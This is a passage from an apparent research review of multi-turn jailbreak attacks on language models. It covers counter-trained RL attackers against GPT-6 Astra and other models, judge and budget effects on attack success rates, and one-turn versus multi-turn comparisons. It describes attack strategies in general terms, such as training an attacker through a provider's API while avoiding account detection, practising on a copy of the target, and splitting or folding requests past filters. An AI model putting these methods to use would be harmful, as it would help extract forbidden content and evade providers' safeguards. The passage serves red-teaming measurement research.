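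| Attacker | Counter-trained? | GPT-oss-120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEMA-Auto | yes | 68.5% / 80.5% | 76.9% / 53.5% | 61.5% / 66.0% | 61.0% / 38.4% |
| SEMA | yes | 54.6% / 61.6% | 70.6% / 40.9% | 59.2% / 54.1% | 59.8% / 26.4% |
| TRACE | yes | 11.0% / 54.1% | 8.1% / 39.0% | 19.0% / 27.7% | 4.2% / 3.8% |
| SEMA-Auto | no | 11.9% / 10.1% | 4.6% / 7.5% | 1.7% / 2.5% | – |
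| Crescendo | no | 23.8% / 47.2% | 8.3% / 9.4% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 3.3% / 3.8% |
| FlipAttack (one turn) | no | 0.6% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.6% | 2.5% / 1.3% |

Counter-training raised SEMA-Auto's attack success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 2% to more than 60%. A model that resists every existing attack may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker trained against it.

TRACE learned almost nothing useful from practicing against GPT-6 Astra, so practice is sometimes not enough. Some of its low scores against other models are due to AdvBench's strict judge, because TRACE trained on the verdicts of HarmBench's classifier. When that classifier judges the AdvBench attacks instead, TRACE's success rate rises from 8.1% to 71.3% against GPT-5.4, but only to 11.2% against GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra may have refused so consistently that TRACE had too few successes to learn from, which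 can happen with GRPO, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

Reading the victim's replies helped little against GPT-6 Astra on AdvBench. SEMA-Auto, which reads them, beat the static SEMA by 1.2 points, or about six requests. On HarmBench, whose requests neither attacker had trained on, its lead was 12 points.

SEMA-Auto's success rate against GPT-6 Astra also depends heavily on the list of requests. According to HarmBench's classifier, the rate is 63.1% on AdvBench and 38.4% on HarmBench, a drop of about 25 points. The average drop for the five ordinary victims is about 9 points under the same judge. The counter-trained attacker may have specialised in the AdvBench requests it was trained on, or GPT-6 Astra may have stronger defences on the subjects HarmBench covers.

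Some of the responses counted as jailbreaks are also mild. In one published conversation, GPT-6 Astra says it will give a non-operational overview, then lists general categories. All three of the paper's judges rated this a jailbreak. The response resembles the partial, high-level answers that OpenAI has trained its models to give since GPT-5.

### The missing one-turn attacker

It is tempting to set FlipAttack's near-zero rates beside SEMA-Auto's 60% or more and credit the difference to the extra turns. But FlipAttack is a fixed transformation that can't learn from the victim, whereas SEMA-Auto practised on it. Feng and colleagues did not counter-train any one-turn attacker. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on HarmBench, the available results are:

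| | No practice on this victim | Counter-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One turn | 1.3% (Jailbreak-R1) | not tested |
| Several turns | 2.5% (SEMA-Auto) | 66.0% (SEMA-Auto) |

Without training against the victim, the multi-turn attacker was barely better than the one-turn attacker. It improved greatly with that training, but a one-turn attacker might have improved too. Measuring what the extra turns contribute would require training a one-turn attacker against the same victim, with the same reward and the same amount of training.

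### Can transfer still reach hardened models?

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a static multi-turn attacker on Llama-3.1-8B in *CoFiBreak*, a paper that shares several researchers with SEMA-Auto. They tested it on Claude Opus 4.6, where its ASR@10 on AdvBench was 71.0%, compared with 11.0% for TROJail. This result suggests that Feng and colleagues go too far when they describe the hardened models as out of reach for an attacker trained only on Llama-3.1-8B.

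CoFiBreak starts from SEMA's reward and adds credit for variety. A plan earns extra credit if it uses tactics that are rare among the other plans for the same request, or if its wording differs from theirs after a program removes the similarity that comes from the request itself. Plans that score too low as attacks get no credit for variety. Variety matters for transfer because victims have different weaknesses. Song and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional framing and Claude Opus 4.6 to step-by-step questioning. An attacker with only one habitual tactic gains little from making ten attempts if the new victim resists that tactic.

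These ten-attempt figures are consistent with the low single-attempt rates in the SEMA-Auto paper. If every request were equally hard, an ASR@1 of 12% would give an ASR@10 of about 72%.

### Ten attempts and fifty

Feng and colleagues also gave the counter-trained attackers ten separate attempts at each HarmBench request. They then used SABER to estimate the attack success rate at 50 attempts for two of the victim models.

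| Victim | SEMA-Auto, measured ASR@10 | SEMA, measured ASR@10 | SEMA-Auto, estimated ASR@50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-120B | 99.4% | 96.2% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.6% | 88.7% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8% | 81.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.2% | 67.9% | – |

GPT-6 Astra resisted retries better than its ASR@1 would suggest. At 38.4% per attempt, ten independent attempts would break about 99% of requests if all were equally hard. The measured 74.2% leaves 41 of the 159 requests unbroken, so GPT-6 Astra must resist some requests much more consistently than others. (The single-attempt and ten-attempt figures come from separate runs, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.)

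The estimates for 50 attempts need more caution because they extrapolate from ten attempts per request, whereas the accuracy figures for SABER given earlier came from 100. For GPT-5.4, the estimate implies that 40 more attempts would break about ten of the 13 remaining requests, but ten attempts reveal least about those requests.

### What counter-training requires

Counter-training doesn't require access to the victim's parameters. Feng and colleagues reached GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra through their developers' APIs, the paid interfaces that let other programs use a model, and used only the text of the replies. But the reinforcement learning stage alone takes about 34,000 conversations of up to seven turns, as it does with SEMA. Nearly all of them are attempts to get the victim to fulfil a request that its provider forbids.

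An ordinary customer might not get that far. OpenAI describes several layers of protection: the model's own refusals, classifiers that check for misuse, and later detection that can lead to action against an account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model also refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Someone training an attacker could lose their account, or the victim could become stricter halfway through. But only one person needs to complete the training. The finished attacker can then try a new request in a few turns, which is much harder to notice.

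An attacker who can't practise on the target model might practise on a copy of it. Angell and colleagues trained a source model to copy a target's answers to harmless prompts, and attacks developed on the copy transferred better to the target. A provider has little reason to block such prompts. Nobody has shown that practising on a copy would be enough to produce a SEMA-Auto attacker that works on GPT-6 Astra.

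Developers face none of these obstacles with their own models. The attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026), which OpenAI trained directly against its own models, had some success against every model it trained on. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra with its latest internal attackers, and that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. SEMA-Auto's much higher success rate doesn't contradict these results, because it comes from requests on other subjects and from an attacker trained specifically to beat GPT-6 Astra.

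Feng and colleagues' tests also fall between a bare model and a finished product. They ran GPT-oss-120B on their own machines, with no added safeguards. For the three closed models, any filters the provider applies to API traffic were presumably active, but the success rates don't distinguish between a refusal by the model and a block by a filter. The researchers gave none of the models a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company usually uses to set up a chatbot. The results are therefore good evidence of what these models can be led to say, but weaker evidence of how often the same conversations would succeed in a consumer app that adds its own instructions and monitoring.

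### Goals the attacker never practised

An attacker may also have to pursue a new kind of goal. AdvBench and HarmBench cover much the same subjects, so success on both is little evidence that an attacker can do this. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested it more directly in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to write adversarial prompts for any goal described in plain language, including kinds of misuse that ordinary safety datasets seldom cover.

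For each goal, a larger model generates specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a checklist for recognising success. The attacker writes a prompt, the victim answers, and a judge applies the checklist. A successful prompt scores 1, a failed one 0, and a malformed one −0.2. The researchers excluded some goals from training.

On the goals it had practised, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the same model before training. On new goals it succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% before training. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B as the victim, reached 37.8% on new goals. Training therefore raised the success rate by 51 points on practised goals, but by only 8 to 17 points on new ones.

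The drop from 85% to 29.4% overstates how much skill the attacker lost. A language model judged success on the practised goals, while fixed programs judged the new ones by looking for particular patterns, so they could miss a success that took an unexpected form. Every attacker scored zero on some new goals because the larger model had changed the goal's details so much that the program didn't check for what the attacker was pursuing. But Padmakumar and colleagues also found that success on some new goals peaked early in training and then declined while success on the practised goals kept rising, so the attacker was probably specialising too.

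## How results change with the judge and the budget

Two teams can run the same attack on the same victim and report very different success rates because they use different judges or budgets.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a program that searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It usually recognises a plain refusal, but it also counts harmless answers, jokes and nonsense as jailbreaks.

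A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier reads both the forbidden request and the reply. A classifier that reads only the reply can flag a refusal because it mentions a bomb, and any classifier can miss kinds of harm outside its categories.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model with written instructions for judging. Its verdicts depend on the wording of those instructions and may change when the model is run again on the same reply.

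A graded judge gives a score, for example from 1 to 5, and researchers choose the cutoff for success. A high cutoff misses partial successes, while a low one counts vague or general answers as successes.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see which judges researchers use. Researchers used classifiers in 39 papers, prompted language models in 35, refusal phrases in 14 and human judges in 13, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge. The team searched for papers in June 2025, before most of the trained attackers described above appeared.

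### Eight judges and one human annotator

Wan and colleagues also gave eight judges from these papers identical replies. They attacked Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with all 520 AdvBench requests, using GCG, a one-turn attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. The first author labelled all 1,040 replies by a written guideline and found 48 successes. Four of the judges made these errors, measured against the human labels:

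| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Other replies counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 |

About 40% of the successes that the refusal-phrase judge reported were false. The HarmBench classifier missed almost half of the real successes. GPT-4o with explicit criteria for harm and a yes-or-no verdict agreed most closely with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

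The success rate also depended on the cutoff for one of the graded judges. It was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only the top score of 5 did. Another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, gave nearly the same rate at every cutoff because its scores clustered at the two ends of the scale.

These errors can reverse a comparison between victims. According to the human labels, GCG succeeded about equally often against the two models, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama-3 look safer. It had missed 14 Llama-3 replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama-3 look less safe, mostly because it flagged refusals to requests about bombs and weapons. (Only the second difference was statistically significant after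 correction for multiple tests.)

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that one person's labels are a reference point rather than the truth. The labels also cover only a single one-turn attack that rarely worked. Multi-turn attacks produce many long, compliant replies close to the forbidden subject, and a judge's error rate on those could be quite different.

### How ActorAttack reached 88.3%

In the SEMA paper, Feng and colleagues tested attackers on GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and scored the results with three judges. The table gives ASR@1 on AdvBench.

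| Attacker | Refusal phrases | HarmBench classifier | Prompted language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ActorAttack | 88.3% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| SEMA | 62.7% | 57.7% | 36.0% |
| Crescendo | 58.5% | 40.2% | 21.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 42.1% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| FlipAttack (one turn) | 31.0% | 24.8% | 3.7% |

ActorAttack scores about 26 points higher than SEMA when any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success, but more than 38 points lower when the HarmBench classifier labels the replies. ActorAttack's two scores imply that on at least 69% of the requests, GPT-oss-20B replied without a refusal phrase but the classifier did not label the reply a jailbreak. For SEMA, the minimum is 5%.

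Feng and colleagues attribute the spread in ActorAttack's success rates across judges to intent drift. In their example, a request for a tutorial on identity theft ended as a question about how a famous fraudster's techniques had influenced modern security. The victim model has no reason to refuse that question, so only the judge that looks for refusal phrases counts the answer as a success.

This explanation is an inference from the scores and one example. GPT-oss-20B might also have given safe, partial answers to questions that were still on topic, or refused in words that the program did not check for. Either would produce the same gap. But SEMA's much smaller gap fits the drift explanation, because its training reward penalised drift.

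The prompted model also cut SEMA's rate by more than a third compared with the HarmBench classifier, although both judges read the original request. In their SEMA-Auto tests, Feng and colleagues likewise found the prompted model stricter than the classifier. That difference affects the results for the four hardened models. These are the success rates of the counter-trained SEMA-Auto with ten attempts at each HarmBench request:

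| Victim | HarmBench classifier | Prompted GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-120B | 99.4% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.6% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.2% | 56.0% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest ASR@1 under both judges, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the judge. The classifier makes it look much more resistant to retries than the other three models. With the stricter judge, it is only 2.5 points below Claude Haiku 4.5, a difference of four requests.

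### Five attacks under the same limits

Zhang and colleagues designed MT-JailBench (published May 2026) to measure the effects of the budget and the judge separately. They reimplemented five attacks based on human-written strategies: Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker (the later name of ActorAttack). Qwen2.5-32B wrote the messages for all five. They tested the attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using the 159 HarmBench requests.

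Each attack ran once with a generous budget and once with a limited one. The generous budget followed the settings in the attack's original paper, with up to 50 victim replies per request. X-Teaming, for instance, could start again with ten different strategies. The limited budget allowed ten replies, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Both budgets limited conversations to five turns.

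There were also three judges, all of them instructions for GPT-4o. Two give yes-or-no verdicts and come from Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door. The third gives a score from 1 to 5 and comes from X-Teaming and ActorBreaker; Crescendo used it too. Zhang and colleagues first reported each attack's success rate by its own judge, then counted only the successes on which all three judges agreed. The results for GPT-4o were:

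| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, all judges | Limited budget, all judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

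The budget mattered most for attacks that depend on starting over or going back. On GPT-5, the limited budget cut Chain of Attack from 81.1% to 45.9% and X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo stayed at about 24%. (Crescendo's five-point gain on GPT-4o amounts to eight requests and could easily be chance.)

The choice of judge mattered most for Foot-In-The-Door, whose success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Its success rate under Chain of Attack's judge was less than half the rate under its own judge, though the two judges are about equally lenient overall. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to that attack.

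After controlling for budget and judge, Crescendo rose from fourth to first on GPT-4o and from last to second on GPT-5, with 18.3% against X-Teaming's 25.2%. Foot-In-The-Door fell from second to last on GPT-5. Crescendo is one of the older and simpler attacks of the five, so some of the apparent progress since it was introduced came from larger budgets and more lenient judges.

The controlled ranking still favours some attacks because each attack's own judge is also its in-loop judge, which determines when the attack stops. Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker use the five-point judge, the strictest of the three, so they continue until they satisfy it. Foot-In-The-Door can stop once it satisfies its more lenient judge, and some of those conversations might have satisfied all three judges if they had continued. Its score of 17.6% therefore probably understates what it could achieve with a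 stricter in-loop judge.

Requiring all three judges to agree also means missing some real successes. If each judge recognises 90% of real successes and their errors are independent, all three recognise only 73%. These judges are the same model with different instructions, so their errors probably overlap. Requiring agreement would then miss fewer real successes, but agreement would also be weaker evidence that a success is real.

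Zhang and colleagues then tested which parts of an attack still mattered under equal conditions by replacing Crescendo's components one at a time with those of the other attacks, allowing 20 victim replies per request. The method of writing messages had the largest effect, while the methods for rewriting failed messages and deciding when to retry had moderate effects. Crescendo's writing method, combined with X-Teaming's rewriting and retry rules, beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 victims. The two exceptions were Claude models, on which plain Crescendo did better. This test used only the five-point judge.

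### Why Chain of Attack scores both 92.5% and 14.5%

Chain of Attack succeeded on 92.5% of the 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o in MT-JailBench's generous setting. Feng and colleagues ran it on the same requests against the same model in the SEMA-Auto tests and reported a 14.5% success rate.

Part of the gap comes from the budget and the judge. In MT-JailBench's results, limiting the budget and requiring all three judges to agree lowered the rate from 92.5% to 44.7%. How much each change contributes to that drop depends on which is applied first. Limiting the budget first removes 12.0 points, and requiring agreement then removes another 35.8. Requiring agreement first removes 43.4 points, and limiting the budget then removes another 4.4.

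Feng and colleagues' success rate of 14.5% is still about 30 points below the 44.7% figure. Their scoring rule accounts for almost none of this gap. They counted only the last reply, but counting a success at any turn raises their figure only to 15.2%. Their choice of judge also accounts for little of the gap, since even their most lenient judge, the classifier Qwen3 Guard, gave 22.6%.

The difference in attacker models may explain the gap better. Feng and colleagues followed the original paper and used Vicuna-13B, which is much older and smaller than the Qwen2.5-32B used in MT-JailBench. For X-Teaming, both teams used Qwen2.5-32B, and the results were much closer, at 59.8% under MT-JailBench's strictest conditions and 52.8% in the SEMA-Auto tests. But a weak attacker model can't explain every gap. Crescendo scored 67.3% in MT-JailBench and 43.4% in the SEMA-Auto tests, where its attacker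 was GPT-4o.

The two versions of Chain of Attack also differ in design. Feng and colleagues found that the original paper and its released code gave conflicting instructions for the in-loop judge, and that the paper was unclear about how the attacker should use the judge's scores. They used a stricter judge of their own instead. Zhang and colleagues' version drafted several plans and chose among them when the budget was large, but drafted only one when it was limited.

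The published results don't show how much each of these differences contributed. To find out, someone would have to run both versions with the same attacker model and score both sets of conversations with the same judges. For now, neither 92.5% nor 14.5% is a reliable measure of how well Chain of Attack works against GPT-4o.

### Judges that decide when to stop

If the judge used during an attack also decides the final result, its false positives inflate the success rate. Suppose a victim model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 5% of its replies as harmful. If these errors are independent, an attack that checks up to ten replies and stops at the first one marked harmful would be falsely counted as a success about 40% of the time.

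Feng and colleagues tested how often the in-loop judges of Crescendo and X-Teaming, both GPT-4o, would again accept a reply they had already accepted. They collected conversations that the judges had stopped as successes and resubmitted each reply to the same judge. X-Teaming's judge accepted the reply again 92.0% of the time, and Crescendo's only 82.8%.

Most of the disagreements were large. Crescendo's judge counts a reply as a success if it scores at least 80 out of 100. When a second reading reversed that verdict, the new score was 0 in 71% of cases. So roughly one in eight of the replies that had ended an attack as a success got the lowest possible score the second time. Repeating the judgment catches only random errors, because a judge that consistently misreads a certain kind of reply will repeat the error.

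A separate final judge prevents this inflation, but the result then depends on how well the two judges agree. TRACE and TROJail both stop when the HarmBench classifier reports success. The prompted GPT-4o-mini judge accepted 61.6% of TRACE's supposed successes and 51.6% of TROJail's. On HarmBench, the classifier gives TRACE an average of 67.9% over the five ordinary victims and the static attacker SEMA 67.4%. The prompted judge gives TRACE 37.0% and SEMA 43.9%. TRACE used the classifier's verdicts both in training and to decide when to stop.

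The comparison with the prompted judge is probably the fairer of the two, but it is biased in the other direction, against TRACE. TRACE may stop at a reply that the prompted judge rejects, when another turn or two would have produced one it accepts. SEMA doesn't have this problem because it never uses an in-loop judge.

### The last reply or any reply

The choice between scoring the last reply and scoring every reply can also change which attack looks better. These are averages over the five ordinary victims in the SEMA-Auto tests, on HarmBench with its own classifier:

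| Attacker | Success at the last reply | Success at any of the first ten turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOAT | 17.6% | 63.0% |
| X-Teaming | 52.2% | 60.1% |
| SEMA | 67.4% | 83.8% |
| TRACE | 67.9% | 72.1% |
| SEMA-Auto | 82.2% | 88.8% |

GOAT's success rate is far below X-Teaming's when only the last reply is scored, but slightly above it when a success at any turn counts. GOAT has no in-loop judge and always continued for ten turns in these tests, so it often went on after a success and ended with a reply that the classifier did not count as one. Against Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate was 5.0% on the last reply and 66.7% at any turn. GOAT's developers had counted a success at any turn, so scoring only the last reply tests it under a rule it was not designed for.

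Counting an attack as successful if any turn succeeds favours attackers that hold long conversations, because they have more chances to succeed. On AdvBench, SEMA's any-turn rate is 88.6% and SEMA-Auto's is 87.0%, but SEMA's conversations are more than twice as long. When Feng and colleagues counted only the first three turns of each conversation, SEMA-Auto led by 85.1% to 82.2%.

An any-turn success rate normally can't be lower than a last-reply rate, but it can be when the turn limit cuts a conversation short. Jigsaw Puzzle, the scripted attack that sends a request in pieces, succeeded on 61.6% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1-mini when only the last reply counted, but on 28.9% when any reply in the first ten turns counted. Its conversations averaged almost eleven turns, so the ten-turn limit often excluded the message asking the victim to put the pieces together and answer.

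Feng and colleagues prefer to score the last reply. They argue that counting a success at any of N turns gives an attacker N chances, so the result should be compared with a one-turn attacker's ASR@N. They also argue that an attacker should know when it has succeeded.

One argument for counting a harmful answer at any turn is that a refusal at turn 7 doesn't undo a harmful answer at turn 4. A person using the attack would read every reply and could recognise the useful one. The any-turn rate is therefore the more natural measure of the harm a chatbot might do, provided that the judge is accurate and the one-turn attacker gets as many replies. It can still miss some harm, because a judge that reads one reply at a time may overlook an answer spread over several.

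### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and the requests and the judge must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

One of their examples violates the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG. For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies under each of 49 text-generation settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one reply per request. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison doesn't show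 which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much retries alone could achieve by sending 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, at a temperature that made its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues used the same requests and about 50 tries for each jailbreak. The best of its 17 methods reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they still suggest that a paper reporting success over many attempts should include plain retries as a baseline.

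Compliance with the same list of requests is also not a valid measure of harmful behavior, because many of the requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy if fulfilled. Llama-2-7B complied with 31% of the full list on the first plain try, which is therefore less alarming than it seems for a model with strong safety training.

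Judge errors can also make a comparison invalid, even when the same judge scores both sides. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $\text{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $\text{FPR}$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

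Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two victims, and a judge labels 80% of each victim's replies correctly. For victim A, the judge counts 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For victim B, it counts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. B looks much less safe than A, although both are equally vulnerable and the judge's overall accuracy is the same for each.

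A judge's error rate can differ between the models being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier team's finding that its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harmful compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks. Attacks that append meaningless characters may draw confused replies, and multi-turn attacks may draw harmless replies close to the forbidden subject. A judge may wrongly count either kind of reply as a success.

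Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each victim and each attack. With those rates, researchers can correct the measured figure:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

In the example, this gives 50% for both victims. To use the correction when comparing one-turn with multi-turn attacks, researchers need human labels for replies to both kinds of attack, because the judge's error rates may differ between them.

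## Experiments that compare one turn with many

An extra turn can help an attacker in three ways. It gives the attacker another chance to get a harmful reply. It adds context, because the victim reads the whole conversation before it answers. It also gives the attacker feedback, because each reply shows what the victim will accept.

Context is the only benefit of a multi-turn attack that requires a conversation. A one-turn attacker can also make several attempts, and it can read a refusal, rewrite its message and send the new version in a fresh conversation. If multi-turn attacks succeed mainly through extra attempts or feedback, one-turn tests with enough retries could find the same weaknesses. The subset argument can't settle this, because it doesn't show how large each benefit is. An experiment can, if it changes one benefit and keeps the request, the victim, the judge and the attacker's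 skill the same, but few experiments do this.

### The same words in one message or several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, came close to changing only the context. They disguised harmful requests by replacing the harmful words with harmless ones, and they included a key to the substitutions. In the one-turn version, the victim received the key and the coded request together. In the multi-turn version, a program cut the same text into pieces and sent them one at a time, with the coded request last.

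The one-turn and multi-turn versions used the same request, wording and target model, and the researchers judged all the replies by hand. The attacker couldn't use feedback because its messages were fixed. The early messages contained no harmful requests, so they hardly counted as extra attempts.

Across 382 attacks on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the one-turn version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn version 24.1%, a difference of about a dozen attacks. But many attacks worked in only one of the two formats. Against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. Against GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message, and none worked only over several turns.

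These percentages come from small samples. The Claude figures could be based on as few as 12 successful attacks, with five working only over several turns and one only as a single message. If the format made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

Gibbs and colleagues also ran each version only once, so luck could explain much of the mismatch. If an attack has a 50% chance of success in either format, exactly one version will work in two-thirds of the cases where at least one does. Running the one-turn version twice would have shown how often the same prompt gives different results by chance.

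The victim's ability to follow the code also mattered. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the one-turn attacks and 16.7% of the multi-turn ones, while Claude 3 Opus understood about 90% of both. Among attacks that the victim understood, the success rates were 28.7% for one turn and 36.1% for several. This comparison is less controlled than the original because the two groups no longer contain the same attacks. The gap between one-turn and multi-turn success rates was 15.5 points when the attacker also asked for the answer in code, and 3.8 points when it didn't.

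### Folding a conversation into one message

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context by using the M2S method to convert multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages. They took 537 successful jailbreak conversations written by people, dropped the chatbot's replies, and used three fixed templates to combine each conversation's user messages into one list. They sent the original messages and the three single-message versions to four victim models.

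| Victim | Original conversation | Each single-message version | Best of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's main reported gain, of up to 17.5 points, compares the best of three single messages with one run of the original conversation, so the one-turn attack had three attempts. With one attempt each, the single message did better in six of the twelve comparisons, once by only 0.1 points, and worse in the other six. Averaged over the four victim models, the original conversations succeeded 76.8% of the time, and the three single-message templates 79.1%, 76.4% and 80.1%. Converting the conversation into one message therefore made little difference on average, although all three templates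 did worse than the original conversations against Llama-3-70B.

Other differences favoured the single message. The judge scored only the last reply in each original conversation, whereas the reply it scored for a converted one answered every item in the list and so gave it more text in which to find something harmful. People had also written the original messages in conversations with other models, so those messages weren't adapted to the replies they received in this test.

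Single messages did about as well as the original conversations at getting some harmful content, but the threshold for success was low, at 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When Ha and colleagues counted only replies with the maximum score, the single message beat the original conversation in two of the twelve comparisons. Against GPT-4o-mini, the share of such replies fell from 31.7% with the original conversations to between 15.6% and 22.9% with single messages.

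M2S is good evidence that a victim's replies often add little to an attack beyond what a list of the user's messages provides, but it isn't evidence that a one-turn attacker would have found those messages. People found them by holding conversations, so the converted attacks still benefit from the feedback those people got from the victim's replies.

Splitting an attack over several turns can help it get past one filter on user messages but make it easier for another to catch. In the M2S tests, Llama Guard 3 let through 66.1% of the original multi-turn conversations and between 56.6% and 58.5% of the one-turn versions. In the word-code experiment, a filter built on GPT-4 stopped every multi-turn attack but missed 14.1% of the one-turn versions. That filter could block an attack by flagging any of its messages, so a longer conversation gave it more chances.

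### Unequal attempts and unequal attackers

*AutoAdv* found a much larger gap than either of these studies, with a success rate that rose from 35% with one turn to 86% with five. The requests and the attacker model, Grok-3-mini, were the same at both lengths, but five turns gave the attacker up to five attempts, because each turn is a complete attempt. The attacker's first message makes the forbidden request in disguise. If the victim refuses, the attacker reads the refusal and makes the request again in a new disguise.

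Retries alone could explain nearly all of the gain, since five independent attempts could have reached up to 88%. Feedback may have helped too, since the attacker rewrote its message after each refusal. An experiment could isolate the effect of context by sending each rewritten message in a new conversation. The attacker could still retry and learn from refusals, but the victim would no longer see the earlier messages.

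Five-turn conversations also gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, up to five chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful jailbreak, because it scored each reply and ended the conversation at the first success.

He and colleagues compared TRACE with one-turn attacks at roughly equal numbers of calls to the victim model, which removes the advantage of extra attempts. But TRACE was trained against the same victim with reinforcement learning, so any lead over a one-turn attack without that training combines the effect of multiple turns with the effect of training.

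A difference in attacker skill also affects the comparison by Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 ready-made multi-turn attacks on 2,665 distinct requests. They grouped the attacks by length, from two turns to six, and had ADV-LLM write one-turn attacks for the same requests. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where one-turn attacks succeeded least often, six-turn attacks had success rates up to 44.8 points higher.

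The requests were equal, but the attackers differed and so did the way their attacks were selected. Song and colleagues had kept a multi-turn attack only if it succeeded in at least 75% of its trials across four open models and their judges, but they did not filter ADV-LLM's messages this way. Choosing the categories where ADV-LLM did worst also makes a large gain likely, because almost any other attack would look better there.

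A smaller test in the same paper avoids this selection by keeping the failures. The researchers sent 50 new requests directly, then had their trained generators turn the same requests into conversations.

| Victim | Direct request | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

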